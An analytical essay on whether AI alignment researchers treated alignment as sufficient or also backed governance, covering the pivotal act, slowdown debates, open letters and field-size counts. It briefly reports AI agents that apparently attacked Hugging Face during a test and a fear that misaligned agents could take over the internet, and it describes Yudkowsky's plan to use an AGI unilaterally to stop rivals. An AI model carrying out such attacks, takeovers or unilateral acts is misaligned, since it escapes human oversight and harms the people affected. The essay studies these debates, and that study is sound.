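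An earlier Asilomar meeting, on recombinant DNA, had gone further than the AI principles, which did not stop any experiments. Grace notes that the biologists who first worked with recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own research, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

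OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will leave a race to help a sufficiently careful rival, but OpenAI itself would have judged whether the rival was careful enough. In the race model, with m and e equal to 1, leaving a race of two teams removes the danger, but leaving a race of five raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.25. The Charter also gives a reason for OpenAI to be in the race, saying that advocacy alone would not be enough and that the company therefore had to be at the forefront of AI capabilities. The Charter scores "acted on", at least on paper, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI writing it if the company's leaders had thought that solving alignment would be enough.

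Also in 2018, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions people should ideally build. Rivalry between companies and between states is one of his main subjects, and he treats technical safety as a related field that governance complements. His work clearly qualifies as "acted on". It is weak evidence of what technical researchers believed, but it shows that Bostrom's institute was supporting governance work years before most governments took an interest in AGI.

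Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment*, given in 2019 while he worked at OpenAI, is better evidence about technical researchers, because he was one. He presented alignment as one part of making AI go well. Another part is competence. A medical system that tries to help but misreads an X-ray is aligned in his sense, but the patient may still die. A third part is coping with the effects of AI that is both aligned and competent, such as shifts in power between countries. Christiano spent the rest of the talk on alignment, which was its stated topic.

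His division treats alignment as one part of AI safety, necessary but not sufficient. This is probably the clearest rejection of the sufficiency claim by a technical alignment researcher before 2023. He made it in the first few minutes of an introductory talk for people thinking about entering the field.

### The pivotal act

By June 2022 Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons why, includes an argument about rivals.

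1. The world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
2. A careful developer therefore can't settle for a system too weak to do harm. A sponge is perfectly safe, Yudkowsky points out, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
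3. Whoever first has an aligned AGI must use it for a *pivotal act*, one very large action that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI.
4. No weak system can do this. Anything able to burn every GPU is also able to kill everybody, so its alignment has to work the first time it operates at that level.

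Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate burning the GPUs. The example is a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be, and he uses it because every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside acceptable opinion to propose in public. He also sets a low standard for success, and would accept a system that did the job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

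This plan accounts for competition, and few people in the dispute give competition a larger role. Without rivals, the second step fails, and a developer could study weak systems for as long as it liked. Rivals determine how powerful the first aligned system has to be and how soon it has to work, and Yudkowsky thinks those two requirements make the problem so hard.

His answer to competition is mostly technical, but it can't be entirely technical. By his illustrative numbers, the leading developer has about two years before others catch up, and less if somebody steals its work. Someone has to secure that lead, decide to destroy valuable property in every country, and then refrain from using the AGI for anything else. A government that learned of the plan would have good reason to speed up its own project or attack the developer's, so preparing to end the race could make it worse. *Summary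 of "AGI Ruin"*, a plainer account by another writer, says that preventing further AGIs might require a high level of coordination, which an AGI would probably be intelligent enough to achieve. The plan would therefore use an AGI in place of a treaty, without giving the people affected a vote.

A pivotal act would itself be a form of governance, and the government would be whichever laboratory got there first.

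*AGI Ruin* supports the sufficiency claim only if alignment is defined broadly. Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Under that definition, alignment is enough for survival by definition, and solving it includes dealing with the competition. In the narrower sense that Casper uses, Yudkowsky's argument implies that alignment is not enough, since a perfectly obedient but weak system would not stop somebody else's system from killing everyone. Critics who quote only his emphasis on alignment miss this implication.

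The four-level scale works badly here because it scores competition and institutions together. Competition shapes Yudkowsky's whole plan and would score "acted on". He discusses laws and agreements mainly to explain why they won't work, which is closer to "mentioned". Grace quotes another essay of his from 2022, in which he says that the problem is not primarily a social or political one of getting people to listen, and that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

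### The case for slowing down

In an essay published on 22 December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had spent about fifteen years on the extraordinarily ambitious plan of building a safe godlike machine. When that proved hard, she wrote, they dismissed slowing down AI as unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She argued that slowing down deserved serious thought and the same standard of ambition, though she did not insist that it was right.

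She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from more dangerous to less dangerous research, or halting some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. Over months of collecting objections, she had heard that restraint in the United States would hand the lead to somebody worse, that regulators would not understand AI, that a delay of a few years was pointless, and that slowing down would betray friends who worked at AI companies. She also suspected that some people had less respectable motives, such as hoping that AGI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, loving the intellectual project, or disliking conflict.

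Grace acknowledges that she relies mostly on her own experience as evidence that the community had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. She notes that the community is large, that she had seen it through "a one-person window", and that things might have been different in Washington. She also grants that people were seriously considering some forms of restraint under other names, and that trying not to speed AI up was already popular. But she was well placed to know what her colleagues said, and she quotes two of them, Byrnes and Yudkowsky, raising the fear of alienating AI researchers or companies.

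The discussion in which Byrnes made his comment gives her some support. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* argued for policies to delay AGI. Its author complained in the thread that everyone they had met either didn't fear extinction from AI or believed in a technical fix and opposed regulation. The author thought postponement was much more neglected than technical safety. But one participant, who had followed the debate since the 1990s, wrote that plenty of people had favoured regulation and delay, especially people who weren't enthusiasts for the technology, and that Bostrom seemed to take a similar approach. Another said that AI regulation was already an active area of research.

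Most of the replies were pessimistic about whether a halt could work. One commenter believed that every safety researcher favoured halting AGI research in some sense, but saw no remotely probable way to do it. The participant from the 1990s said that calling useful regulation "rather difficult" was like calling the invention of time travel "rather difficult". Many governments would have to pass compatible rules and apply them to themselves, while each suspected the others of cheating. If research were driven into secrecy, there would also be no outsider to notice if part of the plan would destroy the world.

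In a part of his comment in the thread that Grace does not quote, Byrnes wrote that if a treaty were the right idea, its supporters would first have to get scientists to care about the dangers of AGI, and after that they might not need the treaty. This is a theory of how institutions change, but an optimistic one, because it assumes that a scientist who takes the danger seriously will act on it while her competitors carry on as before.

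### Was restraint really hopeless?

Grace answered the pessimists partly with historical examples. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, although she guesses it would have economic value and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. These cases show that governments and scientists can forgo a valuable technology. They are less useful for showing how to do it, since one regulator could block the vaccine trials in its own country. The vaccine ban is also an awkward example to use in favor of caution, given how many people the infection killed.

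She also thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every party wants to break. She gave the example of eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without inspectors because they know it would be bad for them. If building AGI really were almost certain to kill its makers, she argued, accurate information might achieve much of what a treaty would.

Her simplest model shows what this depends on. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If either builds, there is a chance p that both lose everything. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's ten. When p is 50 per cent, building alone loses a player one unit on average, so neither should build if the other holds back. If the rival builds, building too loses six units on average and abstaining loses ten, so the player should build.

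Under Grace's payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, building too is better than holding back only when p is below 90 per cent. So both players race when they think the danger is below 45 per cent, neither races when they think it is above 90 per cent, and in between each does best by copying the other. Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, and the thresholds depend on them.

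Yudkowsky and Grace disagreed mainly about whether AI developers could be persuaded of the danger, which neither game theory nor alignment research can settle. Yudkowsky thought the danger was nearly certain. In Grace's game, nobody would build AI if everyone believed that, so the most pessimistic people should be the least troubled by the race, provided everyone shares their pessimism. Yudkowsky's despair about policy must therefore have come from his expectation that other developers wouldn't believe him, and he did say that some large laboratories had leaders who openly disdained talk of AGI safety. Grace was more hopeful. She thought, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown.

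Another of Grace's models is more favourable to technical safety research. In it, a rival puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work the player does also protects the rival's system. Unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player's best choice is to devote everything to safety, even though its chance of finishing first then falls from 50 per cent to zero, because getting the rival halfway to safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the research, and in a conversation Grace recounts, a friend doubted that it would.

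Grace thought the word "we" had confused the discussion, because someone outside the safety community could campaign for a slowdown if doing so would damage the community's friendships with AI companies. The postponement post had made the same suggestion, and a commenter had asked who this group would be and why it would have any influence, which was a fair question in December 2022.

### The replies to Grace

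Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, where peterhartree (2022) had posted a link to the essay. He agreed with many of her points but thought she had grouped very different things together, such as reducing investment in computing power, which slows AI down, and persuading companies to agree on good safety practices, which may not. He added that many of the measures she listed were already happening. He preferred to define slowing down as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems, and he agreed that there was relatively little work on that.

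Brundage partly agreed with Grace. He replied that people in AI policy had been working on restraint, but few had worked on slowing capabilities progress. In a later comment he added that the main obstacle to safer deployment was a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out, more than companies choosing speed over safety, though he warned that this could change. If he was right, a company could have become considerably more careful in 2022 without giving up much to its competitors.

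Other readers objected to the timing. One thought that a year of delay would be worth perhaps ten times as much once researchers could test their ideas on more advanced systems, and that frightening demonstrations would make a delay easier to obtain. This reader wanted people to prepare for a later slowdown. Others feared that cautious companies would obey the rules while reckless ones caught up. People who thought alignment was sufficient would have had little reason to argue about when and how to slow down.

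### What the doubters worked on

Writings from before 2023 make it very hard to argue that leading alignment researchers were unaware of races. They also give little support to the sufficiency claim, unless one adopts Yudkowsky's definition of solving alignment. They do show that some researchers, including Yudkowsky from 2008 onwards, strongly doubted that laws or agreements could work in time. Bostrom and Dafoe were more hopeful about cooperation, as was OpenAI in its Charter.

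Technical work was a sensible choice for people who doubted that anyone could prevent superintelligence or make developers adopt good practices. In Byrnes's terms, their best remaining option was to improve the practices and hope that somebody used them. They could have thought alignment insufficient and still worked on it because they saw it as the only part of the problem they could do anything about.

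The doubt could still have led to neglect. If researchers think policy is hopeless, few of them will check whether it is, and they will then have little evidence that could change their minds. The postponement post asked why anyone needed to know in advance how well a delay would work, when they could try it and see. Byrnes had already given a reason, which was that a failed attempt could turn AI researchers against safety. Hardly anyone had tested that prediction by the end of 2022.

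## What alignment researchers have said since 2023

Three months after Grace's essay, many people who feared AI publicly asked for a slowdown. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. They also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, liability for the harm it causes, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

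Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed the letter. So did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who has since turned to safety research. The online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names only one AI company leader, Elon Musk, as a supporter.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Nine months earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, he had argued that the world couldn't simply decide not to build AGI. He was still very pessimistic, but was now asking governments to try to stop it.

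In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is nearly useless as evidence in this dispute because signing it didn't require support for any particular law or agreement. A researcher who thought only alignment mattered and one who wanted a treaty could both have signed it.

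The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including Russell and Bengio, had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The second condition would keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe. Someone who thought technical success was enough would have no reason to ask for that condition, though they might accept it to get the first.

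### Plans built around alignment

Other writing from the period fits the critics' description better. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published an essay called "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment." He argued that society cares a great deal about safety, and that no government or company board would knowingly allow the release of a system with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. He expected frightening accidents to produce a public reaction like the one to covid, when the United States went from ignoring the virus to locking down within weeks. Only a company that could show its AGI was safe would then be able to release it. He concluded that even someone who cared only about beating China should spend much more on alignment.

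Aschenbrenner feared that China would use an AGI to spread authoritarian rule, so he did not think that alignment guaranteed a good future. But his remedy was to win the race. He expected regulators, journalists and company boards to make unsafe systems impossible to sell without much help from people in AI safety. His essay gets only "mentioned" on the four-level scale, because he assumed a strong institutional response and recommended technical work. The essay is probably the best example of the attitude that Casper complains about.

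One commenter on the essay thought that good rules for releasing AI would be hard to write, and that rules for developing it would be much harder to write but eventually necessary. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this distinction. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late to prevent it.

Another commenter, responding to a companion essay, doubted that alignment was solvable. The commenter worried that saying it was would make companies feel free to accelerate and lead politicians to assume that clever people had the problem under control. This objection would apply even if every alignment researcher supported regulation, because it concerns how other people use researchers' optimism.

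OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment team, in July 2023, is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led the team with him, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. They planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it with huge amounts of computing power. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether they could detect the misalignment.

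Sutskever and Leike also wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new institutions for governance as well as a solution to alignment, so their position qualifies as "necessary". They mentioned other work at OpenAI on misuse, economic disruption and disinformation. But governance gets only part of one sentence in an announcement that is otherwise about engineering. A company recruiting engineers would naturally write it that way, but someone who thought governance was a formality might have too. Leike is less likely to have thought so, because when he left OpenAI in May 2024 he complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

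*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2025, is a stronger rejection of the sufficiency claim. They divide the risks of AGI into four kinds:

- misuse, when a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm;
- misalignment, when the system knowingly does something its developers did not intend;
- mistakes, when the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
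- structural risks, when harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

Structural risks are close to what Casper calls systemic effects, and by definition aligning any one system cannot remove them. The paper, which Allan Dafoe co-wrote, also says that governance is needed to establish common standards and prevent competition from starting a race to the bottom on safety.

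Shah and his colleagues then set structural risks aside and spend a very long paper on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment. Their title presents the paper as technical, so it would be odd to expect it to cover governance at length. A critic could still fairly say that the company identified the institutional problem and worked on the engineering. But the neglect claim depends on whether anyone at Google DeepMind put as much effort into structural risks, and a technical paper can't show that.

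### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

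The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down without committing to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought this was one reason so many people signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also credited the choice of "pace" over "pause" and the lack of explicit detail about how bad the outcome could be.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list made on the day of publication, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the programmer Simon Willison was reporting 1,324 signatures. Fortune (2026) noted the senior people among them, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

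Nobody knows how many of the signatories do alignment work. About eleven gave job titles that mention alignment, counting Micah Carroll, who works on "Misalignment Preparedness" at OpenAI. The true number must be considerably higher. Leike and Shah both signed but listed only their employers, Anthropic and Google. Hundreds of others called themselves "Member of Technical Staff", a title that covers everything from safety research to making models run faster.

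Even an exact number would leave out the alignment researchers who didn't sign. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because Trask took the workforce totals from LinkedIn, and the totals include recruiters and salespeople. Calculating the share of alignment researchers who signed would require a list of everyone doing that work at each company.

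Seventy people added comments to their signatures, and these show that people with different views endorsed the same request. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no individual participant was willing to leave. Carroll wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". A signatory at Google thought that a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and had signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. An OpenAI roboticist wanted the United States to keep its lead.

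### A list fixed in advance

Byrnes named people and organisations in his March 2025 reply to Casper, before many of the statements below appeared, so the reply can serve as a list settled in advance. The table covers the people he named and adds Leike, Russell, Bengio and Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it includes several staff members whose views are public. These staff are a weaker sample, since people willing to comment on an open letter probably care more than most about its contents.

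Four of the people Byrnes named have set out their views at greater length. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should agree to stop work on superintelligence everywhere and put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring. In an October 2023 forum post about companies' own safety rules, Christiano wrote that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would not make them and the public should demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves.

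Holden Karnofsky proposed "if-then commitments" in a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Under such a commitment, a developer says in advance what it will do if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help or, failing that, delay the model. Karnofsky wanted companies to try these commitments voluntarily while governments worked out which ones to enforce.

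| Speaker | Date | Source | What they said | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Sept 2025 | Book with Soares | Governments should agree to stop work on superintelligence | Acted on |
| Nate Soares | July 2026 | Remarks in Mowshowitz | Society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control | Acted on |
| Paul Christiano | Oct 2023 | Forum post | Voluntary company rules can't replace regulation | Acted on |
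| Holden Karnofsky | Sept 2024 | Carnegie essay | Developers should commit to delaying dangerous models that lack safeguards | Acted on |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | July 2026 | Signature in akrolsmir | No comment of his own | Acted on |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | July 2026 | Signature in akrolsmir | No comment of his own | Acted on |
| Ethan Perez, Anthropic | July 2026 | Comment in akrolsmir | Safety teams will meet problems that they need more time to solve | Acted on |
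| Alex Cloud, Anthropic | July 2026 | Comment in akrolsmir | Competition between companies can't produce a solution without governance | Acted on |
| Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Signature in akrolsmir | No comment of his own | Acted on |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Remarks in Mowshowitz | Companies have incentives to go fast despite the risks, so the option to slow down needs preparing | Acted on |
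| Zachary Kenton, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Comment in akrolsmir | More time would allow progress on alignment and oversight | Acted on |
| Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Comment in akrolsmir | The option to slow down is needed until tests can show that an AI will keep behaving well | Acted on |
| Alignment staff, UK AI Security Institute | – | – | No general statement found | Unknown |
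| Stuart Russell | Oct 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Acted on |
| Yoshua Bengio | Oct 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | The same | Acted on |

Little can be inferred from the British researchers' silence, because they could not have signed "Pacing the Frontier", which was for company employees, and because civil servants are often cautious about recommending policy in public.

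Everyone else gets the top score. This is partly a fault of the scale, which gives a two-minute signature the same score as Soares's years of work on a halt. The scores do show that these people include governance when they discuss how AI could go well, but their reasons are more useful for testing the sufficiency claim.

### Time for alignment, or something more?

Kenton, Dotiwalla and Perez all saw governance as a way to give alignment researchers time to finish their work. Kenton wanted the option to buy time because it would help technical research, and he called oversight a tractable problem that needed more work to become robust. Dotiwalla wanted to be able to slow down until researchers could test whether an AI would keep behaving well when it mattered. Perez, who leads an alignment team, wrote that "we're going to hit problems we need more time to solve".

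Soares thinks along similar lines, though he is much less hopeful about what those researchers can do. He called the letter "Pacing the Frontier" decent by 2024 standards but still too mild, in a criticism that Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He objected to the letter's mention of "security measures" and "oversight" because he thought neither could restrain a superintelligence that was improving itself. He wanted society to have the option to stop.

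These four statements are strong evidence against the charge that alignment researchers ignore institutions. They are almost no evidence against the claim that these researchers think alignment is enough, since someone who thought so might also want more time to work on it.

Other people in the table give reasons that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Karnofsky's example is a model that helps a user build a weapon, which an obedient system might do very well. Christiano complains that some companies won't adopt good rules, and the same problem would arise if some companies didn't use a good alignment method. Bengio, in a comment accompanying the October 2025 statement, mentioned malicious use and said that the public should have a much stronger say in decisions about AI. Cloud was optimistic that a solution existed but thought it would require thoughtful governance, and wrote,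 "I don't see how it can arise from competition between AI companies alone."

Some of those who signed in 2026 without giving such a reason had co-written earlier texts that gave one. Leike co-wrote the Superalignment announcement, which called for new institutions. Shah, Nanda and Kenton co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper, which describes harms that aligning a single system would not prevent. Nine of the fourteen people in the table have rejected the claim that alignment would be enough, if we assume that co-authors agree with what their texts say and count Russell because he asked for public support as well as safety. The other five, Yudkowsky, Soares, Perez, Dotiwalla and Hubinger, neither make that claim in these statements nor clearly deny it.

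### Whether company leaders count

The most widely reported calls for restraint in 2026 came from people who run AI companies or direct their research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published "An Alien Mind" on 6 September. He called alignment "the core problem in AI research", according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. He wrote that OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions and would hold back further scaling if necessary. But he also wrote that "broader interventions are required" and that governments should make international coordination a top priority.

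Pachocki believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans* reported. His proposals included voluntary slowdowns, shared safety standards and independent audits, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development*. He also feared an extreme concentration of power if a few people with powerful computers could do work that once took thousands of experts. That danger would get worse if the computers did exactly what those few people wanted, so Pachocki can regard alignment as the core problem and still think that solving it isn't enough.

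OpenAI was still trying to speed up AI research while its top scientist urged "extreme caution" with the pace of AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reported that the company wanted to build a "true automated AI researcher" in less than two years.

Six days after Pachocki's post, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to let them check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

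He had two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building its own successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, similarly misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. "What would you do with the extra time?" he asked. The models of that period were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter's signatories had also asked for regulators, liability rules and stronger institutions, and governments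 could have started on those without deceptive models to study. The critics seem to be right about him here, since he judged the value of extra time mainly by how much alignment research it would allow.

By November his programme was much more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit speed so that AI could not completely take over its own improvement, and it would pace progress at the frontier. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

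He also said that competition can improve safety. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the race model, this would make some precautions an advantage. It works best for precautions that job candidates can see and care about, and there is no obvious reason to think those matter most.

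Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence itself to set an example of safety precautions, and that its racing encourages other companies to race too. If even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate, as he believes, setting that example isn't worth speeding up the race.

Amodei and Pachocki are not alignment researchers by job title, but both might count as such by their publications. Amodei co-wrote a 2016 paper on safety problems that Casper's essay cites as a typical alignment agenda, and Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper on detecting misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Byrnes offered to expel Amodei from the community when Amodei seemed to believe that alignment was sufficient. It would be unfair to welcome him back now that he has written a draft programme for Congress, and equally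 unfair for critics to count him only while he talked about engineering.

The table leaves both men out, and including them would not change its pattern. In the last version of his criticism, which was aimed at frontier companies and their allies, Casper wrote in 2025 that these companies described catastrophic risk mostly as an alignment problem. By late 2026 that no longer accurately described what the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said in public. His suspicion about the companies' interests is harder to dismiss, because a slowdown on the terms Amodei favored would benefit the companies already ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

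Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had also confidentially filed draft documents for selling shares to the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reported that some readers dismissed the September essay as marketing for the share sale, and others thought that pacing was nowhere near enough. A commercial motive is a good reason to watch what Anthropic does, but it would not make the proposals wrong.

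### How much a signature shows

Most people gave up very little by signing "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support work on tools that might never be used, and did not themselves promise to refuse work on faster models, leave a company that opposed the plan, or accept lower pay. The letter was also worded to attract people who disagreed about the danger. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's bolder phrase about the option to stop, but thought that using it would have lost many signatories. Fewer people would have signed a more demanding letter, but we would have learned more about each of them.

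The signatories' employers had made signing even easier, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which takes less courage than contradicting him. She may have believed every word, but we can't tell from her signature whether she would have supported a law that Anthropic opposed, which is relevant to the conduct claim.

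Employers' approval doesn't fully explain how people signed. By Trask's estimate, Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, although both companies supported the letter. Anthropic may attract people who worry more about AI, or the organisers there may have asked more colleagues. And 267 people, including many at the two companies, kept their names from the public, so some evidently still saw a risk in signing.

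Employers can also prevent people from speaking. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism. When such agreements are common, a researcher's silence about her company's conduct in the race is poor evidence that she hasn't noticed it, and praise is also poor evidence of her views.

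The people whose views are easiest to find are unusual. Trask estimated that about 4 per cent of staff at the three organisations with the most signatories had signed, and Mowshowitz observed that a much higher share of the best-known people had. The organisers seem to have concentrated on them. Someone who leads a team gets invited to comment on policy, meets officials, and has a reputation that makes signing worthwhile. Few junior researchers have the same reasons to take a public position, so the fourteen people in the table are a poor guide to what junior researchers think.

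## Where the field's people and money go, and why

The conduct claim is the charge that alignment researchers act as if alignment were enough. Careers and budgets are better evidence on this than signatures on open letters, because signing a letter takes two minutes, while taking a job means giving up other jobs and a grant to one group leaves less money for others.

In 2022 Stephen McAleese, who writes about the size of the AI safety field, estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on everything else, mainly governance, policy and advocacy. (Two people who each spend half their week on safety make one full-time equivalent.) In September 2025 his estimates were about 600 and 500. By these estimates, the ratio of technical workers to others fell from three to one in 2022, the year of Grace's essay on slowing down AI, to 1.2 to one in 2025, the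 year of Casper's.

The real shift towards governance was probably smaller than it appears. Of the 489 non-technical workers on McAleese's 2025 list, 294 belonged to organisations that already existed in 2022, when he estimated that the whole non-technical field had 100 people. Some of those organisations must have grown, but he also included more organisations the second time. His growth curves assume that every organisation has always been its present size. If that were true, the 2025 list, with one duplicated entry removed, would imply 396 technical and 294 non-technical workers in 2022, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. The assumption is wrong, since it would mean DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. But the calculation shows how much of the apparent shift could come from a more complete list.

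Google Scholar profiles provide some separate evidence that governance grew. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Academics choose these labels themselves, so part of the increase may reflect fashion.

Both groups are small. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, nearly three times McAleese's total for the whole field.

### Correcting the count

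McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He said the final number for each organisation was an intuitive guess, and readers soon found things to correct.

One reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Another was surprised to see only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. McAleese had tried to include only teams that worked on safety full time, and acknowledged that he might have missed many people who worked on it part time. He listed governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

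An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that many researchers like him don't belong to organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He also suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. Counting these researchers would make the field larger, but it isn't obvious whether technical safety or governance would gain more, because universities also employ lawyers and political scientists who study AI.

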